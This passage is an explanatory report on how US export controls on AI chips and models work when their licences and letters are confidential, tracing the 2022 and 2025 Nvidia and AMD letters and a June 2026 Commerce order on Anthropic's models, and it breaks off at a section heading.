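# Assessing export controls whose enforcement details are not public

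## What an export control consists of and which parts are withheld

Export controls are laws under which a seller needs government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, buyers or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on items that have both civilian and military uses. Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS publishes its rules under that act as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company may need a licence to ship an item out of the United States, to move an American item from one foreign country to another, or to pass it to a new user within the same foreign country.

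BIS placed controls on advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips, then made versions for China that fell below the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS closed that gap in 2023, partly by counting a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed adjusted for numerical precision. The government has since both tightened and loosened the controls. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it dropped its presumption of denial for some advanced chips in January 2026 and began to judge applications case by case for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria.

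All of that is public, but outsiders cannot look up which companies hold licences, what terms the licences carry, who has received private instructions from BIS, or what inspectors found when they visited a buyer.

### One chip sale from start to finish

Suppose an American company designs a data-centre chip and a cloud operator in China wants to buy a few thousand. The seller first classifies the chip by finding its entry on the EAR's list of controlled items. The most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090. A seller that is unsure can ask BIS, and part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, gives BIS 14 days to answer. The list is public, but only the seller and BIS see the question and the answer.

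Next the seller files a licence application, which describes the chips, the parties and the intended use. BIS staff check the classification, assess how reliable the parties are and consult any intelligence the government has on them. The seller does not see that intelligence. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS must approve it, return it, ask for more information, give notice that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State.

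Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that wants a denial must cite the law and the regulation behind it, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body. Its chair, a Commerce civil servant, normally makes the decision. A department that loses there can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, not counting time when BIS is negotiating conditions with the applicant, officials are checking the buyer, or a foreign government is preparing assurances.

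Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, described its work in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Traditionally, about 1 percent of applications reached the committee and 5 to 10 percent of its decisions went to a higher level, so at most about one application in a thousand got that far. The company learns the decision but not which department raised concerns or what they were. Kim was defending the process against a proposed amendment in Congress, but conceded that closed deliberations do not help companies judge which sales to pursue.

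Officials inside the process can lack information too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2025 that BIS did not give the reviewing departments ready access to all the relevant information, which is held in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials from those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions after everyone had agreed on them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

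The written procedure also doesn't always show who decides. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to unnamed people cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The EAR define no role for the under secretary in licensing except in appeals, so a reader could not learn of such a veto from part 750.

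If BIS intends to refuse the sale, it writes to the seller within five days of deciding. The letter must state the legal basis, but it gives the specific considerations only as far as national security and foreign policy allow, so the seller may get a partial explanation or almost none. The seller has 20 days to respond and can appeal once the denial is final.

An approved licence has a number, a quantity and a dollar value, and is usually valid for four years. It may also carry conditions, such as a volume limit or a duty to report, which the seller must send in writing to the parties they bind. A data-centre operator in China may therefore have a copy of a condition that a rival American chip company or a researcher in Washington cannot get. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

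When the chips leave, the exporter files an electronic record of the shipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* provision makes that record confidential. The Census Bureau uses it to produce public statistics, which do not name the buyer. The State Department, customs officers and immigration investigators use it to enforce the controls.

After delivery, officials may visit the buyer for an end-use check, to confirm that the chips are where the exporter declared and are being used as declared. Congress authorised these visits, as well as inspections before licensing, in the *Enforcement* section of ECRA in the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service notes that the checks have been hard to carry out in China. The findings stay inside the government unless BIS acts on them publicly, for example by adding the buyer to its Unverified List,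 which names foreign parties whose good faith it could not confirm.

If something went wrong, the last step is a penalty, and the public can see much more of this step than of the earlier ones. In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, would pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports. Miller & Chevalier note that this was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allows. BIS also explained the company's mistake. Its compliance staff had used a test from import law, which does not appear in the EAR, to decide that equipment assembled in South Korea was foreign-made. No other official document shows outsiders as much about a single transaction. But the settlement came years after the Justice Department began investigating in 2022, and settlements cover only the cases that BIS found, pursued and closed.

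### Five layers, and what keeps each one out of view

An export control has at least five layers: the rule text, its official interpretation, letters to particular companies, licence decisions with their conditions, and enforcement practice with the evidence behind it. Officials withhold parts of these layers on three grounds.

Some withheld material is classified, meaning that an official has judged that its release would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it until someone with the authority declassifies it. Other material is confidential by statute, meaning that Congress has ordered BIS to keep it from the public, even though it may contain no national secret. The rest is unpublished, but BIS is free to release it at any time. People who demand transparency from BIS often confuse these categories and ask for something that a different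 body would have to grant.

| Layer | Status | What would open it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Public | Nothing further |
| Official interpretation | Written guidance is public; spoken answers are unpublished; advisory opinions to companies are confidential by statute | BIS could publish its general readings; individual opinions need a finding by the Secretary |
| Company-specific letters | Unpublished by practice; how far the statute covers them is arguable | Publication by BIS or by the recipient |
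| Licence decisions and conditions | Confidential by statute | A national-interest finding, a committee vote in Congress, or a new law |
| Enforcement practice and evidence | Settlements are public; case files are confidential by statute; intelligence is classified; priorities are largely unpublished | Declassification for the intelligence, a finding for the case files, a decision by BIS for the priorities |

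The top row needs a qualification, because a rule can remain in the regulations even though BIS does not enforce it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding one such rule, on the worldwide spread of AI chips, but by mid-2026 it had still not removed the text.

The second row causes more trouble than it seems to. Also in May 2025, BIS published guidance warning that Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main rivals to Nvidia's, had probably been made in breach of American controls, so using or servicing them could be a violation. The written guidance left open how close a company had to come to such a chip. Peter Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, reports in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that BIS officials told industry groups they would treat most activities connected with such a chip as a problem. These would include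 supplying a part that someone else will build into a server with an Ascend chip, or providing a software update that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum thought the legal basis for this was unclear and asked BIS to put its reading in an official document. Until it does, companies that heard from the officials know of a wider prohibition than companies that only read the guidance.

BIS has been cutting back the public sessions of its advisory committees, where exporters could question officials, and muting members of the public who dial in. Several former officials quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) doubted that this complies with the federal law on such committees.

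BIS sends several kinds of letters, most of which are not orders. BIS guidance from July 2024 distinguishes "supplier list" letters, "Project Guardian" requests, "red flag" letters and "is informed" letters. The first three alert a company or university to a risky customer and ask it to voluntarily stop dealing with that customer, or to check more carefully before shipping. In early 2024 BIS named nearly 700 foreign suppliers in red-flag letters and did not publish the list. *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain why. Many of the same names were already in a database that BIS was recommending to exporters, so it is hard to see what withholding them protected.

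### The confidentiality clause

The statutory ground for most of the withholding is 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), which sets two standards. In general, officials may withhold information that BIS obtains under the act only as far as a statute permits. But they "shall" withhold a listed class of information unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest.

The clause covers information that anyone submits, or BIS obtains, in connection with a licence application, a record-keeping or reporting duty, an enforcement activity or "other operations" under the act. The examples in the U.S. Code are licence applications, the licences themselves, requests for classification or advice and the answers to them, licence determinations, evidence from investigations, and anything received under an international agreement. The clause also prevents people from obtaining this information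 through the Freedom of Information Act, the usual way to request federal records, by invoking that act's exemption for records protected by another statute.

The clause does not authorise BIS to withhold information from Congress or GAO. BIS must hand over information when either the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction requests it. Neither the committee nor any member may disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. GAO staff may pass such material only to Congress.

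The oldest reason for withholding this information is to protect trade secrets, since an application can reveal a company's customers, prices and technical plans. ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act, had a similar confidentiality clause. The Department of Justice opinion *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the clause was meant to keep certain confidential trade information from the public, not to stop agencies from sharing it with one another. It also concluded that the President could direct the Secretary to make the national-interest finding, and had done so before. ECRA also assigns this finding to the Secretary, so the reasoning probably still applies.

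Defenders of the clause also argue that it encourages candour. BIS relies on what applicants tell it when it grants licences, and an applicant that expected competitors to read its filing would disclose less. That is plausible, but applicants also have a legal reason to be honest, because under part 750 a false or misleading statement voids the licence from the day of issue and may lead to penalties.

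The remaining reason for withholding is to protect sources, which matters when a refusal rests on an intelligence report or an informant. However, the statute's language on protecting intelligence and law-enforcement sources and methods appears in the paragraph on sharing between agencies, not in the one on withholding from the public. The classification system already protects truly sensitive intelligence.

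These reasons justify withholding an application well, but they justify withholding a licence condition much less well, because government officials write the condition and a cap on the number of chips need not expose anyone's trade secret or source. The clause protects the whole licence, so the condition stays hidden along with the customer's name and the price.

### The is-informed letter

An is-informed letter is the strongest of the private letters. BIS uses it to tell a company that it now needs a licence for exports that may not have needed one before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as a confidential, written notice to a specific company.

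BIS's power to require a licence for specific exports comes from separate paragraphs in part 744 of the EAR, which covers dangerous uses and users. Each paragraph addresses a particular concern. These concerns include nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, military end uses, and military intelligence. The paragraph for chips is § 744.23(b), in BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. To use it, BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to one of the uses in that section, such as a supercomputer in China. BIS may then require a licence for a specific export to a certain end user, either by amending the published rules or by notifying companies individually.

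Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give individual notice under § 744.23(b). The notice can be a phone call if a signed letter follows within two working days. Higher officials sometimes sign the letter. Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one that Commerce sent in June 2026 to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

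Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* explains that a letter sets out the items or activities that need a licence, the licence review policy and how to apply. The licence requirement applies from the moment BIS informs the company, and a company that ships without the licence violates the EAR. A 2008 rule in the Federal Register made the paragraphs in part 744 consistent and barred exporters from moving goods already in transit any further without a licence. The current BIS text applies that bar to letters under nine listed provisions, which do not include the chip provision, § 744.23(b). An exporter whose processors are in transit when BIS informs it of the requirement therefore has less guidance than one shipping missile parts.

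A company that knows its chips are going to a forbidden use needs a licence even if BIS has not sent it a letter.

BIS can do this without telling the public because ECRA exempts nearly everything it does under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that makes agencies announce proposed rules, take comments and defend the result in court. Section 4821 adds one duty, to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR. A letter does not amend the EAR, so on the face of the text BIS need not notify the committees before sending one. Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not require formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, the departments that review licences (S&P Global, 2026). BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement on its own, but it must give those departments a chance to object before it grants a licence.

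Whether every letter is exempt from public notice is disputed. Some letters also cite ECRA's power over emerging technologies, which has its own notice procedure. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), lawmakers asked Commerce whether it had followed that procedure before writing to Anthropic.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes letters to individual companies as a fairly regular practice in the semiconductor trade and often a precursor to broader public restrictions. BIS wrote to chip companies in 2022, weeks before it published the October controls, and in 2025 it used company-specific notices again for chips and chip-design software. The advantage of a letter is that it stops the named company's sales the same day, whereas a rule takes months to draft,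 and buyers who hear that one is coming can stockpile.

Until BIS issues the rule, a letter binds only the companies that received it. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, told a defence-industry conference in 2023 that BIS was sending more letters and did not always send them to the recipient's competitors (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says*). One company could be barred from selling its product to China while a rival went on selling a similar one there. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' lobby, had also objected to the 2022 letters. BIS did not comment on Fischer's remarks.

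Some of the inequality follows from the rule itself, because Section 744.23(b) concerns a specific export to a certain end user, and a competitor that does not sell to that user has no reason to get a letter. In other cases, BIS may have overlooked a competitor or chosen not to send it a letter. Nobody outside the government can tell which, because BIS does not publish a list of recipients, and a company without a letter can learn that its competitor received one only if the competitor discloses it.

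## How analysts reconstruct a control they cannot read

Outsiders know about the chip letters of August 2022 and April 2025 mainly because Nvidia summarised each one in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of company disclosures. Lawyers, reporters and think tanks then tried to work out what else BIS might have written. In such reconstructions, analysts use indirect evidence to infer what an unpublished control contains or how officials apply it. The reliability of a reconstruction depends on who produced the evidence and why, and on whether reports that agree come from separate sources.

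### What each kind of source can establish

BIS officials have read the unpublished text, so their written statements are the best evidence of what is in it. But they write for exporters and the press, and they choose how much to release. BIS explains its published chip rules in FAQs. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described one about an exception that lets companies ship certain chips to China after notifying BIS of the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and the parties to the sale. BIS also used it to preview a planned change. Such documents show how officials interpret a published rule, but they rarely help analysts work out what is in an unpublished letter.

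Officials say much less about letters. In April 2025 a reporter asked Commerce about the restrictions that Nvidia and its American rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) had just disclosed. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, a spokesperson replied that the department was issuing licence requirements for "the Nvidia H20, AMD MI308, and their equivalents". The reply confirmed that the requirements existed and covered more than the two named products, but the spokesperson did not define "equivalents".

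Securities filings are strong evidence for simple facts a company already knows, such as the date of a letter or the name of a chip, because a company that misleads its investors risks penalties and lawsuits. But filings deal with what matters to investors, so an analyst who reads only filings can miss a letter that has little financial effect on its recipient. In 2022, for example, AMD disclosed its letter through a spokesman, who told Reuters (2022) that the company did not expect a material effect on its business.

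Filings can also omit things that matter. In a May 2022 order, the SEC found that Nvidia had information that cryptocurrency mining was a significant factor in the growth of its gaming-chip sales but did not disclose this in its quarterly reports. Forecasts are weaker evidence than statements about the past, and US law gives companies some protection when forecasts turn out wrong. In the *Form 8-K* (2025) that disclosed the April restriction, AMD warned readers not to rely unduly on its forward-looking statements. It expected charges of up to about $800 million, and AMD (2025) repeated that figure in the outlook published with its next results. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but six weeks later Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion.

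Companies sometimes tell their customers more than they tell investors, because a customer needs to know whether an order will arrive. In April 2025 Intel, another American chip maker, gave Chinese clients numerical limits that Nvidia had left out of its filing. The public learned of them third-hand, from a Reuters story about a Financial Times report, and Intel did not immediately respond to Reuters. A company's statement about which chips are covered is also only its own interpretation of the letter. AMD said in 2022 that it "believes" its MI100 chip was unaffected, and BIS could have disagreed.

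Leaks can reveal plans that no official document mentions, but they go out of date quickly. On 9 April 2025, NPR's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan as saying that the White House had put restrictions on the H20 on hold. That same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The sources were right that officials had prepared the controls and could impose them that week, but wrong that the White House had paused them. They may have missed a last-minute change, or one of them may have wanted the story published. By 15 April, the day Nvidia disclosed the requirement, Fortune (2025) was citing the supposed pause as an example of the administration's mixed messages on AI.

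Court papers can contain the text of a hidden document, and an opposing party has a reason to challenge anything false in them. However, they arrive late and cover only disputes that reach court. Prosecutors and plaintiffs also select the facts that help their case. Settled agency orders have similar strengths and limits. The SEC's order on mining revealed what Nvidia knew internally, but only years after the sales. If a company obeys its letter, there will probably be no court record.

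Law firms publish alerts to inform clients and attract new ones, often within days of an event. Their lawyers can match a phrase in a company's disclosure to the regulation it probably came from. Lowenstein Sandler (2022) linked the concern about military use stated in Nvidia's first filing to § 744.21 of the EAR, which covers military end uses. McPherson (2022) gave the same legal basis in *BIS "Individual" Notice Impose New Export Licensing Requirement on Certain NVIDIA Chips*. That reading is probably right, but it is inferred from the company's paraphrase. The lawyers' general claims about BIS practice deserve more caution. Lowenstein Sandler told clients that BIS rarely uses is-informed letters, but within three months BIS had given 13 of them to a congressional committee.

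Lawyers' forecasts deserve even more caution. In *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, Miller & Chevalier wrote that the April 2025 requirements "appear to be" is-informed letters. The firm thought they probably foreshadowed a broader and stricter rewrite of the rules. In January 2026, BIS instead loosened its review policy for some chips more powerful than the H20.

### Testing rival accounts of the hidden text

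An analyst should begin by listing the rival hypotheses, including the mundane ones. A letter from BIS might name particular products, set a technical threshold, or do both. BIS might have sent every company the same letter, written a separate one for each, or sent none.

The next step is to ask how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. What matters is the ratio between those probabilities:

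*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)*

Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses gives analysts no reason to favor either. Feng and Allyn got no reply from Commerce or the White House, and Nvidia declined to comment. Such silence is normal whether or not a letter exists, so readers could not use it to judge whether BIS had acted.

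Analysts also have to trace reports to their origin, because ten articles based on one filing count as only one piece of evidence. In September 2022, Lowenstein Sandler and Mayer Brown's *Recent Actions by Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement of Export Restrictions* (2022) both relied on Nvidia's disclosure to describe the new chip restrictions, so their agreement on what BIS had told Nvidia adds no evidence beyond that disclosure.

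Advocacy produces the same problem. On 11 April 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a campaign group, urged Commerce to restrict the H20, citing reported Chinese orders worth $16 billion. The campaign group also cited earlier work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A few days later IFP made a longer argument based on the same orders. Both groups took the figure from one article in The Information, a technology news site, so any error in its account of the orders would appear in both arguments.

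Finally, the analyst should say what evidence would prove the reconstruction wrong. The claim that the letter covers every chip with more than 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would be wrong if a recipient openly sold a chip above that threshold to China without a licence and BIS did not object. The claim that BIS is worried about Chinese AI could not be tested this way, because it is compatible with nearly any letter.

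### The letters of August 2022

The government informed Nvidia of a new licence requirement on 26 August 2022, and the company told investors on 31 August. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* reproduces most of the filing. Nvidia said the requirement covered the A100 (then its main data-centre chip), the forthcoming H100, the related A100X, and any system containing an A100 or H100. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia gave no numbers for these thresholds, describing them only as "roughly equivalent to the A100".

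The requirement applied to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia, where Nvidia said it had no customers. The government said it imposed the requirement because the chips might go to a military use or user. Nvidia estimated that about $400 million of expected quarterly sales to China could be affected. This was a maximum, since customers might buy less powerful chips instead or the government might grant licences.

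Nvidia's first filing made the immediate disruption look worse than it turned out to be. In it, Nvidia warned that it might not finish developing the H100 on time and might have to move some operations out of China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) quotes a second filing, made a day later. By then the government had authorised the exports needed to develop the H100, and had allowed Nvidia to support American A100 customers until March 2023 and to handle orders through Hong Kong until September 2023. Nvidia still needed a licence to sell the chips to Chinese customers.

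AMD gave much less detail. Its spokesman told Reuters that the new requirement stopped shipments of the MI250, its top AI chip, to China. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Government Restricts Export of AI Compute GPUs to China and Russia* (2022), an early secondary report, also listed AMD's older MI100 as covered, but AMD said it believed this was wrong. TechPowerUp also reported that the notice to Nvidia set performance thresholds without naming the A100 or H100. Nvidia named both chips in its filing, but it may have worked out for itself which products met the thresholds.

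Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that in September BIS acknowledged sending is-informed letters to specific companies. BIS said that confirming the letters was in the national interest, which is the test the confidentiality clause sets for releasing protected information. This suggests that BIS considered even the existence of the letters to be protected. BIS also said that the notices came out of a review of its China policies, according to McPherson, but it did not publish the letters.

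Analysts could first properly check their reconstruction on 7 October 2022, when BIS announced its new chip rules. BIS acknowledged in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the rules built on "company-specific actions" and other measures that were "less public". The law firm Hogan Lovells (2022) told clients that the rules codified the letters to chip designers and toolmakers.

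Nvidia's filing was a good guide to one part of the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and required a licence to send them to China. An analyst with only the filing could reasonably have predicted a general threshold close to the A100's performance, because Nvidia had already described one for its future products.

Analysts could not have inferred most of the rest from the filing. BIS also restricted chips and other items for supercomputers in China, tightened the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist, the Entity List, and limited what Americans could do to support advanced chip production there. It set a presumption of denial for most applications under the new chip control, whereas Nvidia had said only that it had no assurance of getting licences. The letters had cited military end use, but BIS based the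 new chip control on "regional stability" and added concerns about weapons design and surveillance. The rules therefore neither confirm nor refute the lawyers' view that the letters rested on § 744.21.

They also do not show who else received a letter. On 22 November 2022, in answer to a request from Representative Michael McCaul, BIS gave Congress a first batch of 13 is-informed letters. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) recorded that no more had followed by mid-January. The two letters known from Nvidia and AMD were therefore a small part of what BIS had sent, though the 13 may not have gone to 13 different companies and some may not have concerned AI chips. McCaul had also asked why some companies received letters, exemptions or grace periods while others with similar products did not, which the published rules did not explain.

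### The H20 letters of April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the published limits, and the chip was well suited to inference (running an AI model after training). Nvidia (2025) disclosed on 15 April that it now needed a licence to export the chip to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies based in those places or owned by a parent there. The US government had informed Nvidia of the requirement on 9 April and said on 14 April that it would last indefinitely. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China.

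AMD's filing, signed a day later, listed the same destinations and kinds of company in nearly the same words. Two legal departments are unlikely to have chosen that phrasing separately, so it probably comes from the letters. AMD identified the MI308 as covered but gave no threshold or reason. It also wrote that it had completed an "initial assessment" of the requirement. If BIS had simply named the chip, AMD would have had little to assess apart from the cost, so the phrase is weak evidence that AMD's letter contained a technical standard.

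Neither company disclosed the licence review policy or the paragraph of the EAR that BIS had used. A Reuters story carried by Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, said it was unclear whether the government would grant any licences.

The technical limit is harder to determine. Nvidia wrote that the requirement covered any chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read and write its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is how fast it can exchange data with other chips. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which carries the Reuters story, gives the figures that Intel reportedly passed to clients. A chip would need a licence at 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input-output bandwidth, or 1,700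 for the two combined. Intel had told its clients the week before, so some Chinese buyers may have known the numbers before Nvidia's shareholders knew of the restriction.

Intel's limits have the same three parts as Nvidia's description, but according to the report the H20 far exceeds them. Read literally, Nvidia's filing would exempt a chip somewhat slower than the H20, while Intel's figures would cover it. Either BIS gave all the companies the same numbers and Nvidia paraphrased them loosely, or BIS set a different limit for each company.

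The GAIN AI bill, whose text the Senate Banking Committee posted, contains the same three figures. Its drafters may have seen the letters, since Congress can obtain them, or they may have copied the numbers from a newspaper. The update below uses illustrative probabilities to show how much depends on which they did.

| Evidence | Probability if BIS used one common limit | Probability if it wrote separate limits | Resulting chance of a common limit |
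|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 50% |
| Nvidia tied the limit to the H20's own bandwidth | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Intel reported lower figures in the same three-part form | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60% |
| The bill repeats Intel's figures, if the drafters saw the letters | 0.4 | 0.1 | 86% |
| The same match, if there was an even chance of copying | 0.4 | 0.25 | 71% |

The last two rows are alternative treatments of the same evidence. If the drafters copied the figures from the press, the match is equally likely whichever way BIS wrote its letters, so the table puts it at 0.4 under both hypotheses. The 0.25 in the last row is the average of 0.4 and 0.1. An analyst who ignored copying would reach 86 percent instead of 71, and one who thought copying almost certain should stay close to 60 percent. A letter to Nvidia or AMD with different numbers would refute the common limit outright.

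Later documents support the choice of measures better than they support the numbers. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) listed memory bandwidth and interconnect speed among the measures BIS "already uses" to control AI chips. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS made memory bandwidth one of two limits for case-by-case review and required applicants to report interconnect bandwidth. The memory limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second, more than four times Intel's figure. But the two don't conflict, because the BIS limit determines which chips it might approve, whereas Intel's figure determined which chips needed a licence at all.

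Nvidia's filing was accurate but soon out of date. It described the requirement as "indefinite", but within about three months, in July 2025, the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025).

### What the Institute for Progress got right

Shortly before Nvidia's disclosure, IFP had argued that many H20 exports were probably already illegal. The H20 fell below the performance limits in entry 3A090, but § 744.23 also requires a licence for less powerful chips if they will go into a supercomputer in China. IFP therefore had to show that the H20 was among the chips covered, that the orders were going to China, and that the buyers would put the chips into something that met the legal definition of a supercomputer. The first two points were easy to show. The H20 was covered because entry 3A991 includes chips that perform at least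 8 trillion operations per second, and the H20 performs 296 trillion in a common low-precision format.

The argument about use depends on how many chips make a supercomputer. Under the EAR, a system qualifies if it can perform 200 quadrillion single-precision calculations per second (200 petaflops) within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP credited each H20 with 74 trillion calculations per second, so about 2,700 chips would reach the threshold. It estimated that they would fit into roughly 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. At about $12,000 per chip, the reported $16 billion of orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent came to about 1.3 million chips. To avoid building a single supercomputer, the three companies would have had to spread them over almost 500 separate clusters. Companies rarely do that, because large connected clusters train models more efficiently.

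The figure of 74 trillion is open to challenge because it is the H20's speed in TF32, a format with less precision than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The chip's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 44 trillion, according to the specifications that IFP itself quotes. At that speed, a supercomputer needs about 4,500 chips, and the buyers would have had to build around 290 small clusters. That is still an implausible way to use so many chips, so the conclusion holds.

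IFP's evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is weaker. Tencent mentioned H20s in published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model, but these covered only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. IFP inferred, partly from an outside analysis, that Tencent used H20s for the main training. If so, the cluster was probably above the limit. IFP calculated that a cluster below the limit would have taken four to nine months, which it thought improbably slow because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months. IFP also acknowledged that the EAR do not specify what counts towards a supercomputer's volume, such as whether cooling equipment does.

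IFP, an outside group working from published regulations, recommended that BIS send Nvidia an is-informed letter under § 744.23. Later the same day, Nvidia disclosed a licence requirement based on the risk of use in a supercomputer. Nvidia's description of the requirement also included memory bandwidth, which IFP had proposed as a future control parameter.

It also matched a decision BIS had already made. Nvidia had received its notice six days earlier, yet IFP was warning that the government was about to let the shipments go ahead. IFP had correctly identified a legal basis BIS could use but did not realise that BIS had acted. That mistake is decent evidence that IFP had no inside knowledge of the letter, since someone who knew about it would probably not have recommended sending one.

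IFP had help from public clues. It cited the NPR report that controls on the H20 were ready. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley had called for such controls in February, and Anthropic had made a similar case to the White House in March. IFP had sent the White House its own proposal on memory bandwidth that month. Officials may have taken up an idea that was already circulating in Washington. If so, IFP got that point right more by influencing officials than by working out what they had done. IFP also had few possible legal routes to consider. BIS had cited military end use in 2022, and § 744.23 was the obvious alternative for a chip that the published limits did not cover.

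After Nvidia's disclosure, IFP added a note saying the government had informed Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. That went further than the evidence, because Nvidia had disclosed only that the requirement addressed a *risk* of use in a supercomputer. BIS can send a letter when it finds that risk unacceptable, without deciding that anyone has broken the law or proving what an exporter knew about its customers. So Nvidia's disclosure does not show that its earlier H20 sales were illegal, or that Tencent had built a forbidden cluster.

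A letter under § 744.23 has to cite one of the uses listed there, so a letter that cites supercomputers does not show that they were the administration's main concern. In July the administration signalled, as part of a trade bargain, that sales might resume, although there was no public sign that Chinese companies had changed how they built their data centres.

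## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, before and after the letter leaked

Analysts could check their readings of the chip letters only against later rules and statements, because nobody published the letters. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest AI models, and Bloomberg published it four days later. Several lawyers had by then written down what they thought it contained, so their accounts could be compared with the letter itself.

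### From the first letter to the lifting

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public, with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

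Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted the same day, the company wrote that the government had ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access during an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

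By the next day, an unnamed US official had confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 15 June, Karen Freifeld of Reuters described a copy Reuters had seen. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would end up with the models. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

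Four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, and an Anthropic customer sued the government on 23 June. Commerce then allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 26 June, and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but access to Mythos 5 remained limited because Anthropic was still working with the government on which further partners could have it.

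### What the early readings got right

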